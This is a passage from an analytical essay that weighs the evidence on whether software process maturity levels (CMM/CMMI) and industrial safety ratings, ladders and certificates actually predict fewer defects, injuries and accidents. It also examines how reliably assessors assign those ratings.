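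*Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (Shah, 2014) reports that projects at appraised companies averaged 12.5 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with 13.5 at other companies. The median, however, was higher at appraised companies, at 13.5 compared with 13.1. The p-value was 0.745, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in four if appraisals had no effect.

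Projects at higher levels had somewhat fewer defects. Nine level 1 projects averaged 13.9 defects per thousand lines, 14 level 3 projects averaged 12.1 and nine level 5 projects averaged 11.69. The sample had no projects at levels 2 or 4. The gap between levels 1 and 3 was statistically significant, but the gap between levels 3 and 5 was not. The level 5 average was only 16% below the level 1 average. The median at level 3 was 13.1, so much of the gap between levels 1 and 3 comes from a few projects with unusually few defects. Shah and colleagues concluded that process affects quality, but less "than one might expect".

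This study has serious problems of its own. The consultancy Capers Jones & Associates supplied the data, which the companies had each collected in their own way. Where a company had measured size by the functions its software performed, a proprietary formula converted this into lines of code. The nine level 1 projects had a standard deviation of just 0.25 defects per thousand lines, so their defect densities were almost identical. That would be strange for unrelated projects, and I suspect that some of the figures are estimates. The comparison also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the projects.

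It is also unclear which defects the companies counted. The 2012 paper describes them as delivered defects, while the thesis describes them as all the defects found. This matters because a mature company might make as many mistakes as any other but catch more of them before release. Its total would then be similar to other companies' totals, even though its customers received software with far fewer defects.

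Shah also cites averages that Capers Jones published for delivered defects. The table sets them beside the 61 projects and the Motorola figures.

| Level | Motorola projects: in-process defects per million assembly-equivalent lines | Shah's projects: defects per thousand lines | Jones's averages: delivered defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 13.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 890 | No projects | 0.44 |
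| 3 | 411 | 12.1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 205 | No projects | 0.14 |
| 5 | 126 | 11.69 | 0.05 |

From level 3 to level 5, defect density drops by 69% at Motorola and by 81% in Jones's averages, but by only 3% in Shah's projects. The densities in Shah's projects are at least 18 times as high as Jones's at the same level, so they probably include many defects that the companies fixed before release. If so, Shah's study could have missed a real benefit to users. But Shah cites Jones's averages without describing the projects behind them, so they are weak evidence for such a benefit.

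Some advocates have made even larger claims about the lower levels. Rifkin (2001), in *Climbing the SEI CMM Makes a Difference on Software Projects*, reported that moving from level 1 to level 2 could prevent 75% of the development errors in a typical business application. In Shah's data, even level 3 projects averaged only 13% fewer defects than level 1 projects.

Shah also compared 93 NASA projects, grouped by process maturity. Average defect density was 49.9 in the low group, 43.2 in the medium group and 36.3 in the high group, although only the gap between low and medium was statistically significant. The high group's average was 27% below the low group's, a larger difference than in the 61 projects. But elsewhere in the thesis, Shah found that staff experience with the platform, the application and the programming language also affected quality. The comparison by maturity didn't adjust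 for experience, so the high group may have had a lower defect density because its staff were more experienced.

Some studies cover only one level, so they can't show whether higher levels meant fewer defects. For example, Agrawal and Chari studied 37 level 5 projects from four organisations and concluded that high maturity reduces the effects of most factors that usually influence quality, effort and schedule.

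### The CMMI Institute's 24,246 appraisals

By far the largest set of figures comes from the organisation that runs the model. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026), published in May, covers 24,246 appraisals from 2020 to 2025. The appraised units reported before-and-after results for 83,379 objectives. Defect density was the most popular, with about 15,500 objectives, and it fell by 22% on average. A unit that went from 5 defects per thousand lines to 3.9 would match that average. The median fall was 18%. (The institute also gives the average as about 28% in one place, without explaining the difference.)

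The institute dropped results above the 90th percentile so that a few extreme claims wouldn't pull up the average, and appraisal teams had to corroborate what each unit reported. These steps make it harder to invent results, but the figures still aren't a test of whether CMMI works.

Each unit chose its own objectives, and a unit is more likely to set a goal for defect density after a bad year or when it already has a plan for improving. A bad year is often followed by a better one whatever the unit does. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how much similar companies without CMMI improved over the same six years. If their defect density also fell by about 20%, perhaps because they bought better testing tools, the CMMI units gained almost nothing extra.

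Results can now also affect the rating, which they could not under the 1995 CMM rules. Appraisers check their findings against the unit's performance report, and at high maturity they must see and corroborate improvement. The report alone doesn't determine the level, but a unit whose figures don't improve will presumably have more difficulty reaching level 5. If level 5 units had better defect trends, it would partly be because appraisers had looked for those trends when rating them.

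Of the 5,120 appraisals in 2025, 75% were at level 3 and 24% were at level 5, with only about 50 at levels 1, 2 and 4 combined. This may be because companies can choose which level to be appraised for, and few want a certificate for a low one. A researcher therefore could not use the 2025 appraisals to compare mature organisations with immature ones. Level 3 could be compared with level 5, but the institute reports the fall in defect density for all units together.

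The figures are even less useful for studying accidents. Only 50 of the 83,379 objectives were about safety management, and about 21 of those concerned safety incidents. The appraised units were also mostly small software teams. About 72% of appraisals covered units with 50 or fewer staff, and 79% of appraised units were in China. The institute was preparing a version of the model for AI, called AIM, which adds AI-specific material to nearly half of the practices. To support AIM, the institute cites positive feedback from pilot users but no defect or incident figures.

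### Why companies improve more than they differ

Shah cites a report that the Chinese company Neusoft cut its defect density by 88% while adopting CMMI, from 0.85 per thousand lines in 2000 to 0.1 in 2005. In Shah's own sample, level 5 projects had only 16% fewer defects than level 1 projects, a much smaller difference than we should see if CMMI had the same effect everywhere.

Part of the explanation is that a before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of all other changes in those years to maturity. Selective publication probably adds to this, since a company that worked for five years to raise its level and saw no benefit has little reason to share its defect records with researchers. The division that Harter and colleagues followed reached level 5, and Motorola already championed the CMM.

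But comparisons across companies can also hide a real effect. If one company logs every typing error and another logs only crashes, the difference in their counts will outweigh a modest difference in quality. Companies at higher levels may also take on harder work. The US Defense Department wanted suppliers at level 3 for its largest programmes, which are unlikely to be the easiest. Shah's estimates are also rough, because they include only nine projects at level 1 and nine at level 5.

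On balance, I think the practices reduce defects in companies that take them seriously. The fall in defects at one early adopter lasted nine years, and Harter and colleagues still found a link between higher maturity and fewer severe defects in operation after adjusting for size and complexity. The gains probably shrink towards the top of the scale. At Motorola, defect density was 54% lower at level 3 than at level 2, but only 39% lower at level 5 than at level 4. It remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from reaching a level rather than from adopting a few good practices such as inspections.

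The evidence is much weaker for a buyer using the level to choose between suppliers. None of these researchers recorded the levels of many suppliers and then counted severe failures in use. The most direct evidence for choosing between a level 3 and a level 5 supplier is Shah's comparison of 12.1 with 11.7 defects per thousand lines, based on 23 projects.

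## Industrial safety: whether better ratings meant fewer accidents

Accidents are much rarer than software defects, so a safety rating is harder to test than a software one. The division that Harter and colleagues followed logged thousands of defects, while a helicopter squadron can go years without an accident. Some researchers have therefore compared a rating with the investigators' findings about an accident that happened soon after it. Others have gathered injury records from hundreds or thousands of workplaces. Ratings look worthless or even misleading in the single-accident studies. The larger studies are more favourable on the whole, though the evidence is better for everyday injuries than for deaths.

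### A squadron rated just before its accident

*‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) examines a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force. In September 2013 the squadron's members filled in a survey based on Hudson's five-level ladder. In October one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The researchers took no part in the official investigation, so they could compare the survey and the investigation as descriptions of the squadron produced by different people a few weeks apart.

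The survey had 28 items grouped under nine indicators, such as openness. Each item offered five descriptions in random order, one for each level of the ladder, and respondents chose the one closest to their own workplace. On fatigue, for example, the pathological answer was that the respondent performs well at critical moments even when tired. The reactive answer was that coffee or a nap makes up for the lack of energy, and the generative answer was that a tired person doesn't fly. Four other researchers had checked the wording by sorting the descriptions from worst to best.

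Of the squadron's 76 pilots and crew members, 31 (41%) answered. For each item, the researchers focused on the most common answer, reasoning that a culture consists of what most of the group share.

The accident happened at the end of a routine training mission. A marshaller, who directs aircraft on the ground, pointed the crew to a parking spot they thought was too tight, so they decided to park on the other side of a helicopter that was already there. This irritated the marshaller, who walked off, which irritated the co-pilot. During a 270-degree turn, the co-pilot noticed a light post, judged it was far enough away and didn't mention it. The pilot in command saw it too, and taxied straight on to gain some distance from the edge of the platform. One of the loadmasters was watching a tent, some bystanders and a fire extinguisher, and never saw the post.

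Boskeljon-Horst and her co-authors then matched 36 findings from the investigation report to an indicator and a level, and set aside 11 that fitted none. Two of the nine indicators had no matching findings, which left seven to compare.

| Indicator | Survey: most common answer to each item | Investigation: levels the researchers gave to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Rule breaking | Generative (63%), proactive (45%) | 6 calculative |
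| Empowerment of employees | Generative (87%), generative (42%), proactive (53%) | 8 generative, 1 proactive |
| Balance between mission and safety | Generative (52%), proactive (45%), generative (38%) | 2 calculative, 1 reactive |
| Openness | Generative (46%), generative (50%), proactive (48%), generative (42%) | 1 proactive, 1 calculative, 1 pathological |
| Perception of one's own limitations | Proactive (55%), proactive (62%), proactive (74%), generative (73%) | 2 generative, 9 pathological |
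| Lessons learned | Pathological (39%), proactive (44%) | 1 reactive |
| Cause of accidents | Calculative (35%), generative (65%), generative (41%), generative (54%) | 1 reactive, 2 calculative |

The squadron rated itself highly, with proactive or generative the most common answer for 20 of these 22 items. The investigation findings were mostly less positive. The gap was widest for people's awareness of their own limitations. In the survey, 73% said watching one another for stress or fatigue was a built-in part of the job. The crew had arrived rested and brought lunch, but when they became distracted and annoyed on the platform, they did nothing about it.

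Openness also looked worse after the accident. Half of the respondents had said that sharing mistakes was standard procedure for them, yet neither pilot mentioned the light post. The researchers point out that this may not have been a lack of openness, since the co-pilot may have seen no need to speak.

The two descriptions matched on empowerment. Respondents said that crews could make their own safety decisions, and this crew did so when it refused the marshaller's spot. The descriptions partly matched on lessons learned. On one item, the most common answer (39%) was that nothing changes after somebody writes a safety report, which is the lowest level on the ladder. The investigators noted that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues call the results on this indicator ambiguous, because 44% also said that accident reports were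 circulated to share lessons. Still, this was the survey's clearest warning, and the accident seems to support it.

### Why one accident cannot show an inverse relation

The paper's title goes much further than these results. If ladders "inversely predict safety outcomes", organisations with higher ratings would tend to have more accidents. Testing this requires ratings and accident counts from many organisations, including badly rated ones, but the Dutch team studied only one squadron, which they chose because it had an accident.

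Suppose 100 squadrons rate high on the ladder and each has a 2% chance of an accident in a given year, while another 100 rate low and each has a 10% chance. The ladder would then predict accidents well, with about two among the high-rated squadrons and ten among the low-rated ones. But a study of either accident in the high-rated group would find a high rating followed by an accident, as the Dutch team did.

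The paper uses "inversely" in a narrower sense, to mean that aspects of the culture which the survey rated as mature appeared among the causes of the accident. Its main example is empowerment, because it reads the investigation as showing that the crew had too much freedom. This is a strange test, because once the accident had happened, a high rating for empowerment could hardly have passed it. A finding that the crew lacked authority would have contradicted the survey, and the paper also counts the actual finding, that they had plenty, against the survey.

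A lot also depends on how the researchers matched findings to levels. The outside researchers checked the order of the survey's descriptions, but the paper mentions no similar check on the matching. Some of the choices are debatable:

- One finding was that distraction had reduced the crew's awareness, since human attention is limited. The researchers treated this as a pathological view of one's limitations, though the same is true of crews at every level.
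- The investigators found no technical fault and so concentrated on the crew's preparation and flying. The researchers treated this as a reactive view of what causes accidents, but it describes the investigators' approach rather than the squadron's.
- The co-pilot saw the light post and did not think it was a risk. This counted as generative empowerment.

A more basic difference between the two descriptions is that the survey recorded what 31 people thought was usual in their squadron, while the investigation mostly recorded what one crew did in a few minutes on one day. The answers were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of that crew were among the 31. People in a squadron who usually watch out for one another will sometimes fail to do so. The crew had taxied on the same platform the week before without trouble, and nobody checked that occasion for irritation and missed radio calls.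 If they were just as common then, they do little to explain why this helicopter hit something. The paper accepts part of this point and suggests that a predictive instrument should also be tested on work that went well.

Managers often want a survey to show which weakness to fix first, and the study does give a good reason to distrust these surveys for that purpose. The survey mostly failed to do so here, since a commander who had read the results in September would have had no particular reason to worry about distraction or crew members keeping quiet.

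Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* had made a similar comparison for Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. Staff answered a safety culture survey in 2003, and the platform had a very serious gas blowout in 2004. According to Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), the operator, Statoil, lost control of a well, and a cloud of gas engulfed the platform but did not ignite. Helicopters took most people off. About 35 stayed, restored the main power in violation of several safety regulations, and pumped drilling mud into the well until they brought it under control.

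Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the incident. According to the Dutch team, the survey's results didn't predict the investigators' findings and even contradicted them. The survey used a five-point scale, which is easy to misread. The Dutch team wrote full descriptions partly to see whether more detail would help, but it apparently didn't help much.

Antonsen argues that when the survey and the investigation disagree, the investigation deserves more trust, because an organisation is more motivated to find the cause of an accident than to examine itself when nothing is wrong. This is a good reason to trust the investigation on the facts of the accident, but a weaker one to trust it on the usual culture, because investigators look hardest at what went wrong. The second case adds little to the first, because both teams started from a place that had just had an accident,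 and neither studied platforms with good survey results and no blowout.

### Star ratings in South African mines

Star ratings offer a better test because auditors gave them to many sites, most of which had no recent disaster. The Northern Miner's *MAPAO reports* describes how an Ontario mine-safety association used a scheme from the International Loss Control Institute, an American body. Two auditors from the industry spent two or three days at a mine. They questioned managers about safety policy, checked how well workers knew it, and examined how the mine reported and investigated accidents. They then gave its safety programme between one and five stars.

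South African mines used versions of the same scheme. Eisner and Leger (1988), in *Safety in South African mines*, examined a decade of accident statistics and found that injury rates had fallen rapidly while fatality rates in underground gold and coal mines had stayed level. They found no evidence that the mines had become safer. They suspected that the star scheme encouraged under-reporting, which accounted for much of the fall in injuries.

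In another paper that year, the same two researchers compared stars with accident rates directly and found no correlation. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, reviews this work and thinks the null result is weak. By then most of the mines had four or five stars, so the researchers could do little more than compare good ratings with slightly better ones. With hardly any one-star mines in the sample, the test could easily miss even a twofold difference in danger between one-star and five-star mines.

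Hedlund makes the same objection to a 1991 analysis by Stephen Guastello, which covered South African gold mines, Australian coal mines and North American industry and also found no effect on accidents. (Guastello later withdrew the significance tests for a different reason.)

The mines' star ratings generally rose over the years, but the fatality rate stayed level. If more stars went with fewer deaths, the rate should have fallen, unless something else was making mining more dangerous at the same time. Hedlund's objection doesn't apply here, because the comparison is between earlier and later years rather than between mines. It is still only a national trend, and the researchers could not say what would have happened without the scheme.

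A public commission of inquiry into mine safety reached a similar conclusion in 1995. It found that such systems had made no perceptible difference to deaths and major injuries overall, and that very large disasters had continued at mines with high ratings, though it accepted that the systems may have helped at some mines. It therefore saw "no basis for encouraging" other mines to adopt them.

### Star ratings in South African factories

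Hedlund ran his own test on manufacturers that used a related scheme. The National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA), a South African body, sent auditors to score about 300 components of a company's safety programme. One component required that stacks of goods be no taller than three times the shortest side of their base. The points added up to a percentage for effort. A company needed at least 91% for five stars and at least 40% for one star.

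The star rating depended on a company's injury record as well as its effort. To earn five stars, a company could have no more than one "disabling incident" for every 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. These incidents were mostly injuries that made someone miss at least a day or shift of work. The limit was two for four stars and five for one star. Using the rating to predict incidents is therefore partly circular, as it can be with Siuta and colleagues' index.

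Hedlund reduced this problem by counting only deaths and permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of a limb. NOSA's auditors didn't ask about these cases separately, but the cases still counted as disabling incidents, so some circularity remained. Hedlund also thought companies were less likely to leave such serious injuries out of their records.

In 2000 he wrote to all 399 manufacturers that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999, and received 234 usable replies. For each group of companies, he calculated how many deaths there would have been at the national rate for manufacturing. For example, the five-star companies had 105,097 worker-years, which at the national rate of 1.28 deaths per 10,000 workers a year would mean 13.5 deaths, and they reported nine. The table also includes NOSCAR, an elite award above five stars.

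| Rating | Deaths reported | Deaths expected at the national rate | Deaths per 10,000 workers a year | Permanently disabling injuries per 10,000 workers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars or fewer | 5 | 5.4 | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| 4 stars | 15 | 12.8 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 5 stars | 9 | 13.5 | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| NOSCAR | 0 | 5.9 | 0 | 2.43 |
| All manufacturing | – | – | 1.28 | 18.15 |

Hedlund concludes that the stars are "a sound although imperfect" predictor of injury rates. The figures for disabling injuries partly support this. Companies with three stars or fewer had more than twice the rate of those with four or five. But four-star companies had a slightly lower rate than five-star ones, so a fifth star did not predict fewer disabling injuries.

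The evidence linking ratings to fewer deaths is weak. The rated companies reported 29 deaths, against 37.6 expected at the national rate, and a shortfall this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from the NOSCAR companies, which reported no deaths. But NOSCAR was open only to companies with no fatal injuries, and a company lost the award if it stopped meeting the conditions, so the absence of deaths is at least partly a result of the award's rules. The other companies had 29 deaths, only slightly fewer than the roughly 32 expected at the national rate.

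Rated companies of every kind had far fewer disabling injuries than the national average, with 107 against an expected 419. The programme may have worked, or the companies that signed up for voluntary audits may already have been safer. Hedlund doubts the second explanation because many of them were foundries, explosives makers and other obviously dangerous businesses, but he had no control group to test it.

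Auditors looked at the previous 365 days, so a company could also skip a year after a death and return with a clean record. Hedlund describes a safety officer who hid the deaths of two contractors this way. About a third of the companies in his sample lacked a rating for at least one of the three years, and he filled many of the gaps by assuming that a company had kept its earlier or later rating. That is sensible, but some of the ratings in the comparison are therefore guesses. The ratings and injuries also come from the same three years, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether a rating predicts later injuries.

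### Asking workers instead of assigning a level

Safety climate surveys ask employees about safety and report an average score instead of a maturity level. This makes it easy to survey many groups, including ones that have never had an accident. In *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, consistently linked better climate to fewer incidents, but they doubted that all of those studies had measured the same thing.

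They collected 1,504 survey items from 30 years of research and found that some had little to do with climate. One was "My job is hazardous." A roofer will agree with this more than an accountant, and will also be injured more often, however seriously each employer takes safety. A survey that includes such an item will seem to predict accidents when it is partly just identifying dangerous jobs. The team removed items like these, along with duplicates and badly written ones, until 133 were left. They sorted the rest under seven headings:

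- leaders' commitment to safety
- communication
- training
- co-workers' practices
- equipment and housekeeping
- workers' involvement
- rewards

They then cut the list further and tested the new survey on five samples of workers from different industries and cultures.

For some of these samples, the researchers had the organisations' own incident records from before and after the survey. The order matters because a work crew that has just seen a colleague injured will probably think less of its managers' commitment to safety, whereas incidents after the survey can't have affected the answers. In both periods, Beus and colleagues found fewer recorded incidents in the workgroups with better scores.

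This result is better evidence about prediction than the squadron or the platform, because it compares groups with different scores and different numbers of incidents. It also gives some reason to take employee surveys seriously. The squadron's answers may have been too favorable, but if every group overrates itself by about the same amount, the scores can still rank the groups roughly correctly.

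The team also found that past incidents were nearly twice as strongly linked to a workgroup's average answers as to one person's answers, although the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because averaging removes some individual quirks. It also suggests that a single company-wide score could hide differences between careful and careless crews.

It is less clear how far this supports ladders. Hudson's ladder covers some of the same ground, such as how freely workers report problems, so a site that moves up it should also tend to get a better climate score. But a climate score only places a site on a scale. It isn't evidence that organisations pass through five distinct stages, or that moving from calculative to proactive reduces accidents by any particular amount.

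### Certified workplaces

Most research on audited safety systems concerns certificates, which a workplace either has or lacks. The most widely studied certificate is for OHSAS 18001, a health and safety management standard that the British Standards Institution published in 1999. Like the CMM, the standard lists processes an organisation should have, and auditors check for them. It doesn't require a low injury rate, so it avoids the circularity of NOSA's stars.

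*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) has the strongest design of any study discussed here. The researchers combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data on individual workplaces. They first found a selection effect, in that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

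To find out whether certification itself helped, the study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones using propensity scores, which estimate how likely a workplace is to get certified given what is known about it. It then compared how injuries changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, suppose injuries fell from 10 to 7.2 a year at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at their matches. That is a 28% drop with certification and a 10% drop without it. The certified workplaces would have had 20% fewer injuries than if they had followed the same trend as their matches (7.2 instead of 9).

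Viswanathan and colleagues estimated a 20% reduction in all injury and illness cases and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

This design accounts for trends that affect all workplaces, unlike the before-and-after figures in software. But it can't fully separate the effect of certification from other changes made around the same time. A company that decides to get certified may also appoint a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries without the certificate. Employers also supply the injury figures themselves, and some could report fewer of their injuries once they have a certificate to protect.

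*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, a Spanish study by Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), seems at first to contradict the American one. It used a national survey of 5,147 organisations, 1,898 of them certified. Certified organisations had slightly fewer minor accidents (54 per 1,000 employees compared with 62) and fewer serious ones (0.80 compared with 1.27), but neither difference was statistically significant. Their rate of fatal accidents was nearly thirteen times as high (0.586 per 1,000 compared with 0.046), and this difference was significant.

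A few deaths in small businesses can greatly change the study's death rate. Its overall rates match a simple average of each organisation's own rate, so a business with ten employees counts as much as one with 1,000. One death in a ten-person business is a rate of 100 per 1,000 employees. About 11 such deaths among the 1,898 certified organisations would produce the entire rate of 0.586.

Some of the accidents may also have happened before the company was certified. Interviewers asked managers whether their company had a certificate now and how many accidents it had recorded in the previous two years. A builder that sought certification because a worker had died could therefore be counted as a certified company with a death.

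Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also found that certification was more common in industries with more accidents. They call this a negative selection effect. The American team found a positive one, but both could be right. Dangerous industries are under more pressure to show they take safety seriously, so more of their companies get certified. Within an industry, safer companies may find it easiest to get certified. A buyer could then reasonably take a certificate as a good sign when comparing two builders, but not when comparing a builder with a bank.

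Smaller studies had mixed results. The Spanish team's review cites studies of 149 Spanish companies and 211 American manufacturers that found better safety after certification, and two studies, covering ten companies in Colombia and Iran, that found no clear benefit. It also describes a matched study by David Levine and Michael Toffel of nearly 1,000 California companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001, a standard for managing quality rather than safety, had a slight fall in injuries. This gives some support to the idea behind the CMM that orderly work has benefits beyond those intended.

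However, a certificate is much simpler than a maturity level. The American result suggests that having an audited safety system is better than not having one, but not that moving from level 3 to level 4 would bring another 20% reduction. Researchers could apply the same design to maturity levels by rating several hundred sites, tracking their injuries for some years, and comparing the sites that moved up with similar ones that didn't. NOSA's star ratings come closest to a graded test on this scale, but the expected order did not hold between four and five stars.

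### Injuries, deaths and disasters

The favourable results mostly concern injuries that people survive. Deaths are so rare that even a large study can miss a real improvement. Hedlund explains that counts of rare accidents usually follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. He expected 37.6 deaths, so chance would often move the count up or down by about six. If the safety programme had prevented 20% of deaths, the count would have fallen by seven or eight, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

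With 100 expected deaths, the standard deviation would be ten, so a 20% reduction would be two standard deviations, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. At South Africa's death rate, 100 expected deaths would require nearly 780,000 worker-years, over two and a half times as many as Hedlund had.

The lack of a clear effect on deaths may therefore reflect small numbers. Deaths may also have different causes from most injuries, as Hedlund notes in trying to explain why his companies did so much better on one measure than on the other. A programme that makes people stack boxes properly and wear gloves might prevent many injuries without making a gas blowout any less likely. If so, a 20% fall in recorded injuries would be weak evidence that the risk of an explosion had fallen.

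There are too few disasters to settle this by counting them, so people tend to argue from individual cases. Hedlund describes a 2012 fire at a textile factory in Karachi that killed at least 262 workers, who could not escape because the exits were locked and the windows barred. Three weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. This one fire can't show that certified factories burn more often, just as the Dutch accident couldn't show an inverse relation. But it counts against the audit more heavily than the rotor strike counts against the squadron's survey. The auditors should have seen the bars and locks, unless somebody fitted them in those three weeks, while no survey could have recorded the crew's passing irritation in advance.

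## Whether the levels measure one thing

When a rating fails to predict accidents, the practices behind it may be useless, or the rating may measure them badly. A level can predict something only if two competent teams assessing the same organisation would give it roughly the same level. The practices should also tend to occur together, or one number can't represent them all. An organisation at level 4 should have all the practices of one at level 3, and more. The levels also have to distinguish between organisations, which CMMI's levels hardly do now that nearly all appraisals end at level 3 or level 5.

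Researchers have studied agreement and consistency fairly carefully for software ratings, but much less for safety culture ladders.

### Whether two teams would agree

*Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) describes trials of SPICE, an international project to write a standard for assessing software processes. In two of the trials, the assessors split into two teams. Under the guidelines, the teams were to have similar experience, attend the same interviews, read the same documents and rate the same processes without conferring.

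The teams agreed on 77% of the ratings for software design at one organisation, and on 78% of those for quality management at another. Some agreement happens by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the teams always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. It was 0.59 for design and 0.70 for quality management, "moderate" and "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb. The two kappas differ because the teams would have agreed by chance about 44% of the time on design but only 27% on quality management.

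These are decent results, but they come from just two organisations, and the teams agreed less about the higher capability levels. The design also removed a large source of disagreement, because separate appraisal teams may sample different projects. Nine of 34 assessors and ten of 27 respondents from the assessed organisations thought the assessment results depended too much on the team's expertise and judgement.

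Jung and Goldenson (2002), in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model*, report what looks like better agreement in a later trial of CMMI, where two parallel teams rated 79 goals in a level 5 appraisal and differed on only five. That is 94% agreement, but teams agree easily when an organisation meets nearly every goal. If each team had passed 95% of the goals at random, they would have agreed about 90% of the time, and the kappa for 94% agreement would be only about 0.33. Even one disagreement can matter a great deal, since under the staged rule a disagreement over a single level 2 goal could separate level 5 from level 1.

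### Whether the practices go together

Jung and Goldenson's main study used 676 CMM assessments that assessors reported to the SEI between January 2000 and April 2002. The levels separated organisations better then than they do now: 14% were at level 1, 44% at level 2, 26% at level 3, 9% at level 4 and 8% at level 5. The researchers wanted to know whether an organisation that passes one process area tends to pass the others at the same level. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha:

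α = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here N is the number of process areas, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose half of a group of firms pass all five areas and the other half fail all five. Each area then has a variance of 0.25, and the five variances add up to 1.25. The total scores are all either 5 or 0, with a variance of 6.25, so alpha is 5/4 × (1 − 1.25/6.25) = 1. If passing one area were unrelated to passing another, the variance of the total scores would also be 1.25, and alpha would be 0.

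Jung and Goldenson set 0.9 as the minimum alpha for a rating that people use to make important decisions. Not every assessment covered the higher levels, so they calculated alpha for four overlapping groups.

| Assessments included | Level 2 areas | Level 3 areas | Level 4 areas, with level 5 where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 676 | 0.95 | – | – |
| 408 that covered levels 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.96 | – |
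| 156 that covered levels 2 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 78 that covered levels 2 to 5 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.97 |

Every alpha is above 0.9, which the researchers attribute mainly to well-trained assessors using a standard method. The two alphas of 1.00 are weaker evidence than they appear, because only one organisation in each of those groups was at level 1 and all the others had by definition passed every level 2 area. Each perfect score therefore means that one organisation failed all five areas in the analysis.

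The model may also produce some of the consistency. A firm that wants a level 2 rating will set up all the level 2 areas at about the same time, because the rating requires all of them. The areas would then correlate even if they had no natural connection. Jung and Goldenson warn that their sample was not random, since organisations either volunteered for assessment or had sponsors who required it. They also cite Krishnan and Kellner's questionnaire study of 45 projects at one large company, in which alpha was only 0.70. That study used a five-point scale rather than pass or fail, so it could record partial progress.

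A high alpha within each level does not show that the levels together measure one quality. Jung and Goldenson examined this with factor analysis, which groups items that tend to rise and fall together. They found three groups: the level 2 areas, the level 3 areas, and the areas at levels 4 and 5 combined. Level 5 was therefore not clearly distinct from level 4 in these data. However, only eight of the 78 organisations assessed on every level were rated at level 4, so the analysis had little chance of separating the two.

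Groups like these three could appear even if maturity were one thing and every firm completed the levels in order. Suppose 90 of 100 firms pass a level 2 area, and ten of those 90 also pass a level 5 area. No firm passes the harder area without the easier one, yet the correlation between the two is only 0.11, because most firms that pass the easier area fail the harder one. Counting the firms that pass an advanced area while failing a basic one would be a better test. Jung and Goldenson recommend studying such cases, but they don't report how many there were.

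### A consistent rating can still be wrong

Five questions about tidy paperwork would probably have a high alpha, whether or not tidy paperwork prevents accidents. Agreement between assessors has the same limitation. If prepared answers mislead every assessment team to the same degree, the teams will agree on the wrong rating.

Goldenson and colleagues describe a study by El Emam and Madhavji that shows how widely a measure's consistency and its ability to predict can differ. The study measured four aspects of maturity in 38 information systems departments and compared them with how well each department had identified users' needs on one project, judged partly by the users' satisfaction and commitment.

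| Aspect of maturity | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with quality of service to users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard processes and products | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Project management | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Effective use of automated tools | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Documented organisational goals, and alignment with them | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Only the last correlation was statistically significant, so the least consistent scale was the best predictor. None of the four scales correlated significantly with the quality of the resulting models and cost analyses. With 38 departments, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.32 to be significant, so the study could have missed weaker links. Still, project management had the highest alpha and little relation to the result, so alpha alone would have been a poor basis for choosing among these scales.

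### The 1991 argument over grades

The best-known dispute about the statistics of maturity levels began before the CMM was finalised. In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined the SEI's system for grading defence contractors, particularly whether the grades were statistically reliable. They concluded that it was "so seriously and fundamentally flawed" that the SEI should abandon it rather than revise it.

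The 1987 method set a 90% pass mark for asterisked questions, so a project could drop a whole level because of a few mistakes by the assessors. Suppose a level has ten such questions, so a project can miss one but not two. If a project follows all ten practices, but the assessors have a 10% chance of wrongly marking any given one as missing, it will fail the level about 26% of the time.

Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Comments on 'a critical look'*, arguing that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the evaluations, how they worked in practice and the statistics behind the levels. They pointed out that the SEI told evaluators not to base their recommendations for awarding contracts on maturity grades. They also reported an alpha of 0.9 for the questions at levels 2 and 3, though Goldenson and colleagues note that the reply gave no details.

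The instruction to evaluators is a reasonable answer to the charge that the grades were unfair to contractors, provided that evaluators followed it. It doesn't show that the grades were reliable and, if anything, suggests that the method's designers did not trust the grade for its most obvious use.

The alpha of 0.9 doesn't help much either. It measures how closely the answers to different questions are related, but a contractor near a pass mark needs to know whether a second evaluation would give the same level. Alpha also rises with the number of questions, so 81 questions with an average correlation of just 0.1 give an alpha of 0.9.

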